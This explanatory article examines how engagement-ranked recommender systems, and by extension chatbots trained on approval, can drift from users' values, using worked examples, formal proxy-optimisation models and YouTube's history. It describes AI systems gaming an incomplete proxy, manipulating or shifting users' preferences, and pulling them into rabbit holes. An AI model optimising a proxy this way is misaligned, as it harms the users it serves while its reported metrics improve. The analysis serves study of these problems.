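# Recommender systems and chatbots that drift from users' values while engagement rises

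## How feeds are ranked and what engagement leaves out

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. These systems fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and the product lists of online shops. Amazon put the first widely known one online in the late 1990s, recommending products that other buyers of the same item had also bought. Social networks followed in the 2010s for a practical reason: Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, tells this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

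Most of these systems learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Engagement is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for whether people benefit from what they see, which is hard to measure. The two often rise together, but when they don't, a system that keeps getting better at raising engagement may serve its users worse while every figure its operators watch improves. The same problem arises when developers train chatbots on users' approval.

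### One post on its way up a feed

Suppose Ana opens a social media app, and the millions of posts it could show her include a video of two strangers shouting at each other over an airport seat. The process for choosing what she sees is less secret than people tend to assume. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company posts, engineers' papers and leaked documents, and found much the same stages on all the large platforms.

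Automated moderation first removes posts that break the platform's rules, but the quarrel breaks none. A fast, rough model then cuts the remaining pool to about 500 candidates. On X, the candidates are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that a model matches to the user's history, according to the description X (2026) published with its feed code. Ana does not follow the account that posted the quarrel, but she has lingered on similar videos, so it becomes a candidate.

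A larger model now estimates the probability that Ana will take each of several actions if she sees the post. X lists fifteen, from liking, replying and reposting to muting, blocking and reporting the author. In Narayanan's summary, the model bases these estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The estimates for any one person are poor. On most platforms, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. But across millions of people, the estimates are accurate enough to build a business on.

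The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + …

Engineers set the weights by hand, or let another algorithm pick the ones that most improve an overall measure such as retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or longer. Actions that signal dislike get negative weights. The form of the calculation has changed little. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation modelled on an older ranker that X had released, uses the same sum with four actions, while the current system has fifteen. X's description doesn't give the values of the weights, and in its comment *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubts that releasing part of the code clarifies much.

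Platforms sort posts by score, then make a final adjustment for variety, for instance by lowering the scores of other posts by an author who already appears near the top. They also subtract points for posts that look like clickbait or low-quality news, so Thorburn and colleagues stress that no platform optimises for engagement alone.

The quarrel about the airport now competes with a second post for a place in Ana's feed. In it, a former colleague of hers plainly explains the city's new rent rules, and Ana is about to renew her lease. If asked to choose, she would pick the post about the rent rules and gladly never hear about the airport again. The weights and probabilities below are invented.

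| Action | Weight | Airport quarrel | Rent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Share | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hide | −20 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| **Score** | | **0.54** | **0.30** |

The quarrel video ranks higher, although Ana is three times as likely to like the other post and ten times as likely to hide this one, because she is apt to type an annoyed reply and replies carry a large weight. An engineer could reverse the order by cutting the reply weight below 5.2 or by raising the penalty for hiding from 20 to about 47. Facebook's real weights went through revisions of this kind. But a lower reply weight would also push down the news of a friend's baby, which people answer with congratulations. Suppose another user, Ben, loves airport quarrels and has exactly the same four probabilities as Ana. The video scores 0.54 for him too, and no choice of weights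 would give the two users different scores, because the sum contains no term for being glad to have seen it.

Ana watches the video and replies, and her reply goes into the data for the next round of training. She doesn't respond to the rent rules because they are far down the feed and she never reaches them. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the resulting loop, in which users' behaviour becomes data that shape the algorithm, and the algorithm decides what users see, which produces more behaviour. Engineers know that people pay more attention to items at the top and try to correct for it, but the loop can still magnify chance differences in popularity. In the MusicLab experiment of 2006, which Lerman cites, participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than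 the rest, but they were different songs in otherwise identical runs, and quality as judged by a control group predicted success poorly.

### Why companies count engagement

A company may well want its users to be content and to come back next year, but that goal does not help a model choose between two posts in a fraction of a second. Narayanan argues that nobody has a good way to trace one ranking decision to its effect on a person months later, whereas every post on the screen immediately produces a record of what the user did. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record on more than half a million of them, far more data than any survey collects.

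Platforms that depend on advertising need people to click, view and share this week and this quarter, which gives them a commercial motive to rank for engagement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of recommender specialists, adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences. But the link between advertising and ranking is looser than this suggests. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that services funded by advertising often choose posts and advertisements with separate recommenders that have separate objectives. Subscription services, which depend on renewals, also struggle to optimise for the long term, and a platform without advertising would still need something to measure.

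Engagement ranking works by the companies' own measures. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on evidence gathered at a workshop with people from seven large platforms. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users something close to a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Over the next three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The ranked feeds used quality filters as well as engagement predictions, so the difference reflects the whole ranking system. Time spent is also a form of engagement, so the fall doesn't show whether users were worse off, better off or about the same.

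Companies turn such figures into decisions with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on live users. Suppose an engineer proposes raising the reply weight from 8 to 10. The company applies the new weight to a random group of users, keeps the old weight for a comparable group, and after one or two weeks compares clicks, posts seen and perhaps some quality scores. If the numbers rise and nothing looks broken, everyone gets the new weight. The next proposal starts from there, so a long series of small changes can produce a feed that nobody planned.

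A two-week test can miss long-term effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. In another Facebook experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, a random group of users got a feed with fewer quality terms, which weakened its defences against clickbait and ad-filled pages. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A test that stopped in the first month would have favoured the feed that was worse for the company itself. Some firms keep "holdout" groups, who go without recent changes for six to twelve months. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run such experiments continuously, for a year or longer, and publish the results.

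Longer tests face a different obstacle because the outcomes people worry about hardly change. Ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread; 0.2 SD usually counts as small) after one to six months. By the usual statistical conventions, a company needs about 6,300 answered surveys in each group to detect a difference of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 to detect 0.01 SD. These null results are evidence against an ordinary feed adjustment making the average user noticeably unhappier within months. They do not rule out harm to small groups. Effects that spread from person to person also remain possible, because an A/B test assumes that one user's treatment does not alter another's experience.

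### What people do and what they say

Ranking by behaviour relies on revealed preference, which is what a person seems to want, judging by what they do. Stated preference is what the person says when asked. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on how feeds affect people's sense of who they are, shows how much the inference from behaviour can miss. A user might scroll past one video and stop on the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more, or it may have caught her eye even though she thinks such videos are a waste of time. She may have watched it because she hated it, or not watched it at all because her spouse had started talking to her. The log records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown takes the underlying point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that choices alone cannot establish what people prefer.

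People's behaviour can give conflicting evidence about what they want, because they may choose both to scroll and to limit their scrolling. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. Although there was no reward for doing so, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

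Defenders of revealed preference have a reasonable answer. Narayanan imagines suggesting to a Facebook engineer that work-related posts should rank higher during office hours. The engineer replies that it isn't the company's place to decide that, because people may secretly want to goof off. People do flatter themselves in surveys. Cunningham and colleagues also report that answers shift with the wording, and that a question like whether a post was "worth your time" draws mostly fours and fives out of five. One platform's models for predicting survey answers reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones. Asking people about a preference can also create it. Stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, but they are useful because their errors differ from those of clicks, and disagreements between the two need explaining.

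Lerman's explanation is functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour an algorithm optimises for and the human goals its predictions should serve. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more uniform than considered judgements, and therefore easier to predict, so a model trained on behaviour learns mostly from them. Feedback loops then reinforce the pattern, and across millions of users it produces collective effects such as hostility between groups. On this account, neither more data nor better prediction would help, because the mismatch would remain even if a system predicted engagement perfectly. The paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. It explains persuasively why clicks mislead, but its argument that this leads to political polarisation and adolescent mental illness is much weaker, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still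 dispute how social media affects mental health.

### Autonomy

A feed could satisfy Ana's wishes and still wrong her if those wishes were not really hers. This is a question of autonomy. A person is autonomous when they act on desires that they endorse on reflection and that they formed without hidden steering.

The idea of endorsement comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. Ana wants to watch the quarrel but wishes she didn't want to. When she keeps acting on the first desire, she is, in Frankfurt's terms, estranged from her own will, even though nobody has forced her to do anything. Brown, who discusses this estrangement under authenticity, thinks current recommenders cause it by design, because they learn from behaviour that correlates poorly with the desires people endorse.

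Steering raises the question of where desires come from. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose work Brown discusses, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting, in real time, when young people feel stressed or useless.

Neither part shows up on an engagement dashboard, the screen of daily figures that a product team watches. The log records a click Ana endorses and a click she regrets as the same event. Hidden steering is even harder to detect, because the company would have to know what Ana would have wanted after a different year of posts, and whether she understood what was influencing her. If the steering succeeds, she clicks more and becomes easier to predict, which the dashboard shows as progress. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, noted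 that the principle still had no specific formal definition, and proposed building one from self-determination theory, a branch of psychology with established ways of measuring autonomy.

Such a measure could not count every change in what users want as harm. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, observe that people often consent to a recommender changing their tastes. Someone might join a music service to learn to like jazz, for example. Brown tells of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting stories and playlists with lesbian themes. That looks like a gain in self-knowledge, but Brown worries that users rarely learn why a suggestion appeared. A feed may show a man gay-themed posts because of where he lives, and he may conclude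 that they reflect his behaviour.

### The value basin, and three failures that look alike

One way to picture when such problems correct themselves is the value basin, the range of behaviour from which ordinary corrections return a system to the values its makers intended. The system is like a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a small push but settles somewhere else if pushed over the rim. The term has no standard definition or measurement, and is useful mainly for asking what the corrections are in a given case and whether they still work.

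Efforts to reduce clickbait have partly worked. Early recommenders optimised for clicks and so rewarded misleading headlines. Designers added measures such as the time a reader stays on a page, and later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe this sequence as normal industry practice. They also warn that replacing clicks with time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to quantify.

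Discussions of drift often confuse three different failures. In one, the system was never aligned. If the weights favoured angry replies from the first day, and Ana already disliked quarrels then, nothing has drifted, and returning the system to its original state would not fix the problem. Functional misalignment is mostly a failure of this kind.

A feed can drift from users' values only if it starts close to them. Suppose that at launch most replies came from friends talking to each other, so the weight the ranking formula gave to replies was a fair guide to what people valued. Then creators notice that quarrels draw replies, and they post more quarrels. The formula stays the same, but it now rewards quarrels. A design change can have a similar effect. Thorburn and colleagues note that when a platform enlarges its like button, people press it more and a like means less. Regular surveys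 over several years would show a growing gap between what the formula rewards and what people value.

Surveys would miss preference shift, in which the system changes what its users want. After a year of airport quarrels in her feed, Ana may have come to enjoy them, and she would say so in a survey. Her clicks and her answers would then agree, and by either measure the feed would serve her well. Small formal models can cleanly separate this case from the other two. With a live product, a researcher would have to compare Ana with similar people who spent the year with a different feed, and even a clear difference would show only that the feed had changed her tastes. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether she would endorse those tastes if she knew how she acquired them.

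## Three small models of a rising metric and falling value

Nobody can directly observe how much users of a live feed value what they see, so it is hard to find the point where a rising metric stops helping them. That point is easy to find in a mathematical model, because the modeller writes down what people value before optimising. The three models here are small enough to work through by hand. In one, the proxy leaves out part of what people care about. In another, people do things they would rather not do. In the last, recommendations follow viewing habits that earlier recommendations produced.

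### A fixed budget and an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who hands a task to a machine but can describe only part of what they want. Their example is a recommender whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum:

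U = A + B + C + D

A feed has limited space and its users have limited attention, so the four cannot all grow at once. The model turns this limit into a budget:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because the attributes are squared, each one-point increase in an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising diversity from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B. Suppose the feed starts reverse-chronological, with plenty of diversity and well-being (7 each) and little revenue or engagement quality (1 each). These starting values are invented, and the table assumes that A always equals B and C always equals D.

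| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide until utility reaches 20. At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough budget to add seven times as much revenue. When all four attributes are at 5, the exchange is one for one. By the time revenue reaches 7, each small loss of diversity adds only a seventh as much revenue. Someone who cared about both would have stopped at 5, but the proxy doesn't include diversity, so any exchange that adds revenue counts as an improvement, and the exchanges continue until no diversity is left.

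Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped the designers, since every pair in this example leads to 14.1.

Starvation does not always lower utility, though. If the budget were simply A + B + C + D ≤ 20, each unit of diversity would always buy exactly one unit of revenue, and utility would stay at 20 however lopsided the feed became. For optimisation to push utility below any level one cares to name, two conditions must hold:

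- Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Diminishing returns are roughly enough to ensure this: the more there is of an attribute, the less utility another unit of budget spent on it brings.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

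The table shows only a mild case because its neglected attributes stop falling at zero, since a negative amount, once squared, would use up budget again. If designers required diversity and well-being to stay at 3 or above, the feed would stop at a utility of 18.8, which is higher than where it began. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an attribute that can keep falling, with each further drop freeing resources for the proxy.

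Two remedies also follow from the model. One is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but the designers would have to protect things they could not measure. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it always targets whatever currently yields the most utility per unit of budget. In the example, the designers should target revenue and engagement quality at the start and stop when all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep raising utility if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people supervising it. The fight against clickbait somewhat resembled this process. But someone has to notice that well-being has become scarce, and the designers left it out of the proxy because they had no good way to measure it.

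Putting every attribute into the proxy is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an artificial agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. For some ways of trading off the two, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

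### Goodhart's law and how hard to push

The table shows an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy, observing that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

How badly a measure fails depends partly on its errors. Suppose each post's score equals its true value plus an error. A system that selects for higher scores then selects for both value and error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values. As extreme errors become more common, the link between score and value among the top-scoring posts disappears, and selecting harder doesn't help. If they become more common still, the link turns negative, and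 selecting harder lowers the value of the selected posts. For example, if a post can score extremely well by starting a pile-on, but no post can be extremely valuable, pile-ons will fill the top of the ranking.

The strength of optimisation also matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts without any information, unless its designers specify what they want in impractical detail. But with the right limit on optimisation, even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on the starting point. They call this Goldilocks' law. The result about capable agents concerns systems far more capable than a feed ranker, and it rests on a strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome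 (or one cluster of similar outcomes) reveals nothing about the others. The result about limited optimisation fits the table well, since a team that stopped optimising early would have kept all of the gains.

### One user with two selves

The designers in that model knew that their proxy was incomplete. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead describes a platform whose only goal is to maximise its users' utility, not advertising revenue. The platform cannot observe utility, so it assumes that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves more.

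They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host kindly refills it, though the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right thing to do.

In the model, a user looks at one item after another and has two selves. An impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to the item on the screen. A reflective self, "system 2", looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe the situation:

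- **Value (v̄)** is the average utility that system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the user would gain by spending the time of one item on something else.

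To find the expected length of a session, start with the items that system 2 wants. Call their expected number N. The user views one item, and with probability q she is back where she started, so N = 1 + qN, which gives N = 1/(1 − q). Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 may still keep her there. Call the expected number of extra items M. With probability p she views one more and then faces the same risk again, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Together:

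expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each item that system 2 wants brings v̄ and costs W, the value of the time. Each extra item still costs W but brings nothing. Therefore:

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If system 2 expects negative utility, the user never opens the app, and session length and utility are both zero. Otherwise, greater moreishness lengthens the session and, all else equal, lowers the user's utility.

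Here are three catalogues with invented values and W = 1:

| Catalogue | v̄ | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Salad with a longer span | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.25 | 9.75 |
| Junk food | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.00 | 0.50 |

Suppose the platform serves the ordinary salad and runs an A/B test of the junk food. Sessions grow from 5.25 items to 9, and the platform sincerely concludes that users are happier, although their utility has dropped by almost 90%. If it had tested the salad with the longer span instead, sessions would also have grown much longer, but utility would have doubled. The platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether utility rose or fell. Changing its motives would not help either. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a charitable outsider who re-ranked the feed through a browser plug-in would make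 the same mistake with the same data.

Suppose the platform keeps raising the moreishness of the junk food. At p = 0.81, sessions reach 9.26 items and utility is down to 0.24. At p = 0.82, expected utility falls below zero and the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The platform's dashboard shows engagement rising steadily until the user leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions leave the user with exactly zero utility.

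Moreish content is not always bad for people, because it may also be more enjoyable. In a catalogue where q = 0.8 and value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 2 + p, utility climbs from 5 with no moreishness to about 6.5 at p = 0.55. It then falls to zero near p = 0.9, where sessions last more than 14 items. A platform that started with no moreishness would be right to raise engagement until p reached about 0.55.

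Engagement is a good guide throughout if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. By the paper's bound, if p never exceeds 0.05, v̄ stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best catalogue produces sessions of five items, maximising session length reduces the user's utility by at most about 0.6, out of a possible utility of roughly 5. The equal-value condition matters even for users with no impulsive self, because a platform can lengthen their sessions by offering a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

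A platform can find out which kind of catalogue it has by surveying people after sessions of different lengths, or by checking whether a change that lengthens sessions also drives some users away altogether. It can also insert a prompt to take a break. If many people leave as soon as the prompt appears, probably only system 1 was keeping them there.

### Helping the reflective self

It would seem natural to recommend only what the reflective self values, but people may not choose it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, tell how one of them ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix, in the days when it posted DVDs, and returned it unwatched four months later. (The same person finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.)

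Their model gives every option an enrichment, which is what it is really worth to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. People choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6, and the alternative to watching a film is scrolling on another app:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
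| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Good thriller | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Scrolling elsewhere | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends the documentary, the user scrolls instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the thriller, she watches it and gets 6. So a platform acting in her interest should recommend things that are somewhat tempting, and how tempting depends on what she would do otherwise. For a student who ought to be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, a recommender that accounted for temptation did better than ones that ignored it. The approach suits services like Netflix, where people pick what to watch, more than feeds in which they see almost every post the system recommends.

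Users can also try to steer the algorithm. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-selves model to users who know that the system learns from them. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 decides for how long. Suppose a user watches a tempting video for ten minutes and a video she values more for four. If she always accepts the better video, she must refuse the tempting one more than 60% of the time before it becomes the less engaging choice. She also gives up whatever pleasure the refused videos would have brought. Only users who plan far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the algorithm pulls the others towards its own objective. Adding a button that takes a click and brings no direct benefit can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan, because pressing it signals real disinterest.

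### A memory of ten videos

In *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023) leave out utility and look only at the feedback loop. Their recommender stores the last ten videos a user watched, and the catalogue has two types of video, A and B. If three of the last ten were type B, the next recommendation has a 30% chance of being type B. The user always watches what the system recommends.

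Let type B be quarrels, like the airport video that caught Ana's attention. Three of her last ten videos were quarrels. Here is one possible run, in which each new video pushes the oldest out of the memory:

| Step | Ana watches | Oldest video, now forgotten | Quarrels in last ten | Chance that the next is a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 30% |
| 1 | quarrel | other | 4 | 40% |
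| 2 | quarrel | other | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | other | quarrel | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | quarrel | other | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | quarrel | other | 6 | 60% |

The run could easily have gone the other way. But if the count ever reaches ten, every later recommendation is a quarrel, and if it reaches zero, Ana never sees a quarrel again. Mathematicians call these absorbing states because the process can enter them but not leave. Le Merrer and colleagues simulated 100 users with a catalogue of 1,000 videos, 100 of them type B. With random starting histories, a user has about a 35% chance of starting with no type B videos. In the simulation, 31 users did, and they stayed at zero. Over 50 rounds, more and more of the others reached zero or ten, and given enough time all of them would.

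The rule has no bias towards quarrels. Recommending them in proportion to their share of the last ten videos amounts to picking one of those videos at random and copying its type, so the average share across many users stays at 10%. But the quarrels become concentrated among fewer users. At first most people see a few, and in the end about ten users in a hundred see nothing else while the other ninety see none. An audit that looked only at the platform's average would miss this change.

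The term "value basin" also has a literal meaning in this model. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system moves towards and then stays in, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. The rabbit-hole model involves chance, so each history has a probability of ending at each attractor. Recent videos count for more because they stay in the memory longer and have more chances of being copied. Ana has a 49% chance of ending up with nothing but quarrels if her three quarrels are the newest videos in her history, but only an 11% chance if they are the oldest, even though the next recommendation has a 30% chance of being a quarrel in both cases.

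Suppose Ana would like one quarrel in every ten videos. Neither attractor gives her that mix, and nothing in the model pushes her feed back towards it when chance moves it away. Her feed can therefore start out exactly right and still drift to an extreme.

A little randomness creates such a push. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) proposes that a system should usually match the user's current opinion but show something different with a small probability ε, though this lowers engagement. In Ana's feed, this might mean drawing one recommendation in ten at random from the whole catalogue. Even after ten quarrels in a row, she would then have a 9% chance of seeing something else next. Users can have the same effect by sometimes ignoring the recommendations, which removes the absorbing states in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022).

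Randomness may not be enough if creators adapt as well. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024) models a system in which recommendations shift both what users like and what creators make. In the model, users and creators end up in two opposed clusters even if the system mixes in a little random traffic, as some platforms do, so that every creator has some chance of reaching every user. A random recommendation then hardly helps, because the creators within each cluster all make similar things. The proof does not show how long the clusters take to form, which could be much longer than any platform lasts.

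### What the models assume without evidence

The budget model assumes that the things people value compete with each other. Sometimes they do, but Facebook's two-year experiment suggests that quality and use can rise together, since users whose feed had fewer quality terms ended up less active. The model also assumes that optimisation runs to its limit. No one has measured the exchange rate between, for example, revenue and community well-being on a real platform, so no one can tell whether a given feed is still approaching its best point or already past it.

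The two-selves model has some support from the people who limited their own phone use and kept to those limits. Their behavior shows that self-control problems exist, but it doesn't give the value of p for any real catalogue. Neither does Lerman's argument about quick, emotional reactions, though it would put many platforms closer to the junk food. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users can accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit and that their tastes stay the same, though they acknowledge that habit formation may play a major role in overconsumption. Their most debatable assumption is that system 2 is always right. Someone who regrets an evening of silly videos may have needed the rest and may simply be ashamed of it.

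Le Merrer and colleagues call their model an extreme case. YouTube's product chief said in 2018 that around 70% of viewing came from recommendations, while the model assumes 100%. When the researchers' bots watched twenty children's videos in a row on YouTube, about 40% of the recommendations were still for videos not made for children, so the real system was still far from an absorbing state.

The rabbit-hole model also has no measure of whether anyone is worse off. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) includes one. In its simulations, feedback loops made users behave more alike, and those whose behaviour converged most tended to lose the most utility. But that result depends on giving the simulated users fixed tastes, which recommendations can match well or badly, and the users in the rabbit-hole model have no tastes.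 A person who watches only quarrels might be trapped, might have found what she always liked, or might have come to like it because of the feed. Her history in the model would be the same in all three cases.

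## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

In 2012 YouTube assumed, like the well-meaning platform in the two-selves model, that people who watch for longer are happier. This was reasonable because clicks, the measure it was giving up, were worse.

### Views and watch time

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team cared about views above all else. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* recounts that engineers set a learning algorithm to maximise clicks, and views surged. When the engineers looked at what users were doing, they found many hopping quickly from one video to the next, partly because the recommendations poorly matched what those users wanted.

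*On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, YouTube, 2021) describes a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise the footage, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video does the same. If the fan needs six clicks to find the footage, YouTube records six views, but it would have recorded only one if it had recommended the right video first. Counting views therefore rewarded creators for misleading titles and the recommender for bad recommendations.

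In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time, and in October it extended the change to search. Views immediately fell by 20%, while the time people spent watching rose. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) told creators that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. It also warned that shortening or padding their videos would not reliably help, because the system counted how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

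YouTube accepted a 20% drop in its headline figure, which few companies would do, and the change probably did help the tennis fan. But YouTube's main evidence that viewers had benefited was that they watched more, and watch time was the new target.

The company then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. In 2012 people were watching about 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so the goal required more than a sevenfold rise. YouTube reached it. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cristos Goodrow* opens with the figure of over a billion hours a day. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company thought the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

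Goodrow acknowledges a milder version of the problem, saying he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The invented figures below show how three measures would rank three videos, each offered to 1,000 people. "Valued minutes" are minutes watched by people who would give the video four or five stars.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Valued minutes |
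|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wimbledon highlights" (really a fan talking) | **120** | 0.5 | 60 | 6 |
| Late-night compilation | 80 | 15 | **1,200** | 300 |
| Real match highlights | 60 | 8 | 480 | **384** |

Ranking by watch time demotes the misleading video but puts the compilation first. To rank the real highlights first, YouTube needs to know what viewers thought of the time they spent watching.

### Predicting answers to surveys that nobody took

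A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 YouTube also had an internal measure called "quality watch time", although the company was still working out what quality meant. According to Goodrow's 2021 account, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only videos rated four or five towards "valued watchtime".

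Most viewers never rate anything, so YouTube trains a model to predict how they would have answered the survey. Some people who watched the airport quarrel filled in the survey, and for each of them YouTube has a rating and a history of earlier viewing. The model learns which kinds of viewers give which ratings to which kinds of videos. When the quarrel becomes a candidate for Ana, who has never filled in a survey, the model uses her history to estimate her rating at, say, 2.4 stars. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the same in principle as predicting a like or a reply. They cite a 2019 paper in which YouTube's engineers describe predicting survey answers with a deep neural network and using the predictions in ranking.

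YouTube checks the model by comparing its predictions with some survey answers kept out of the training data. This catches poor predictions for people who answer surveys, but these people may be few and unusual. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes another video platform, where a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of the viewers who see it click on it. A million views would therefore yield fewer than 100 responses.

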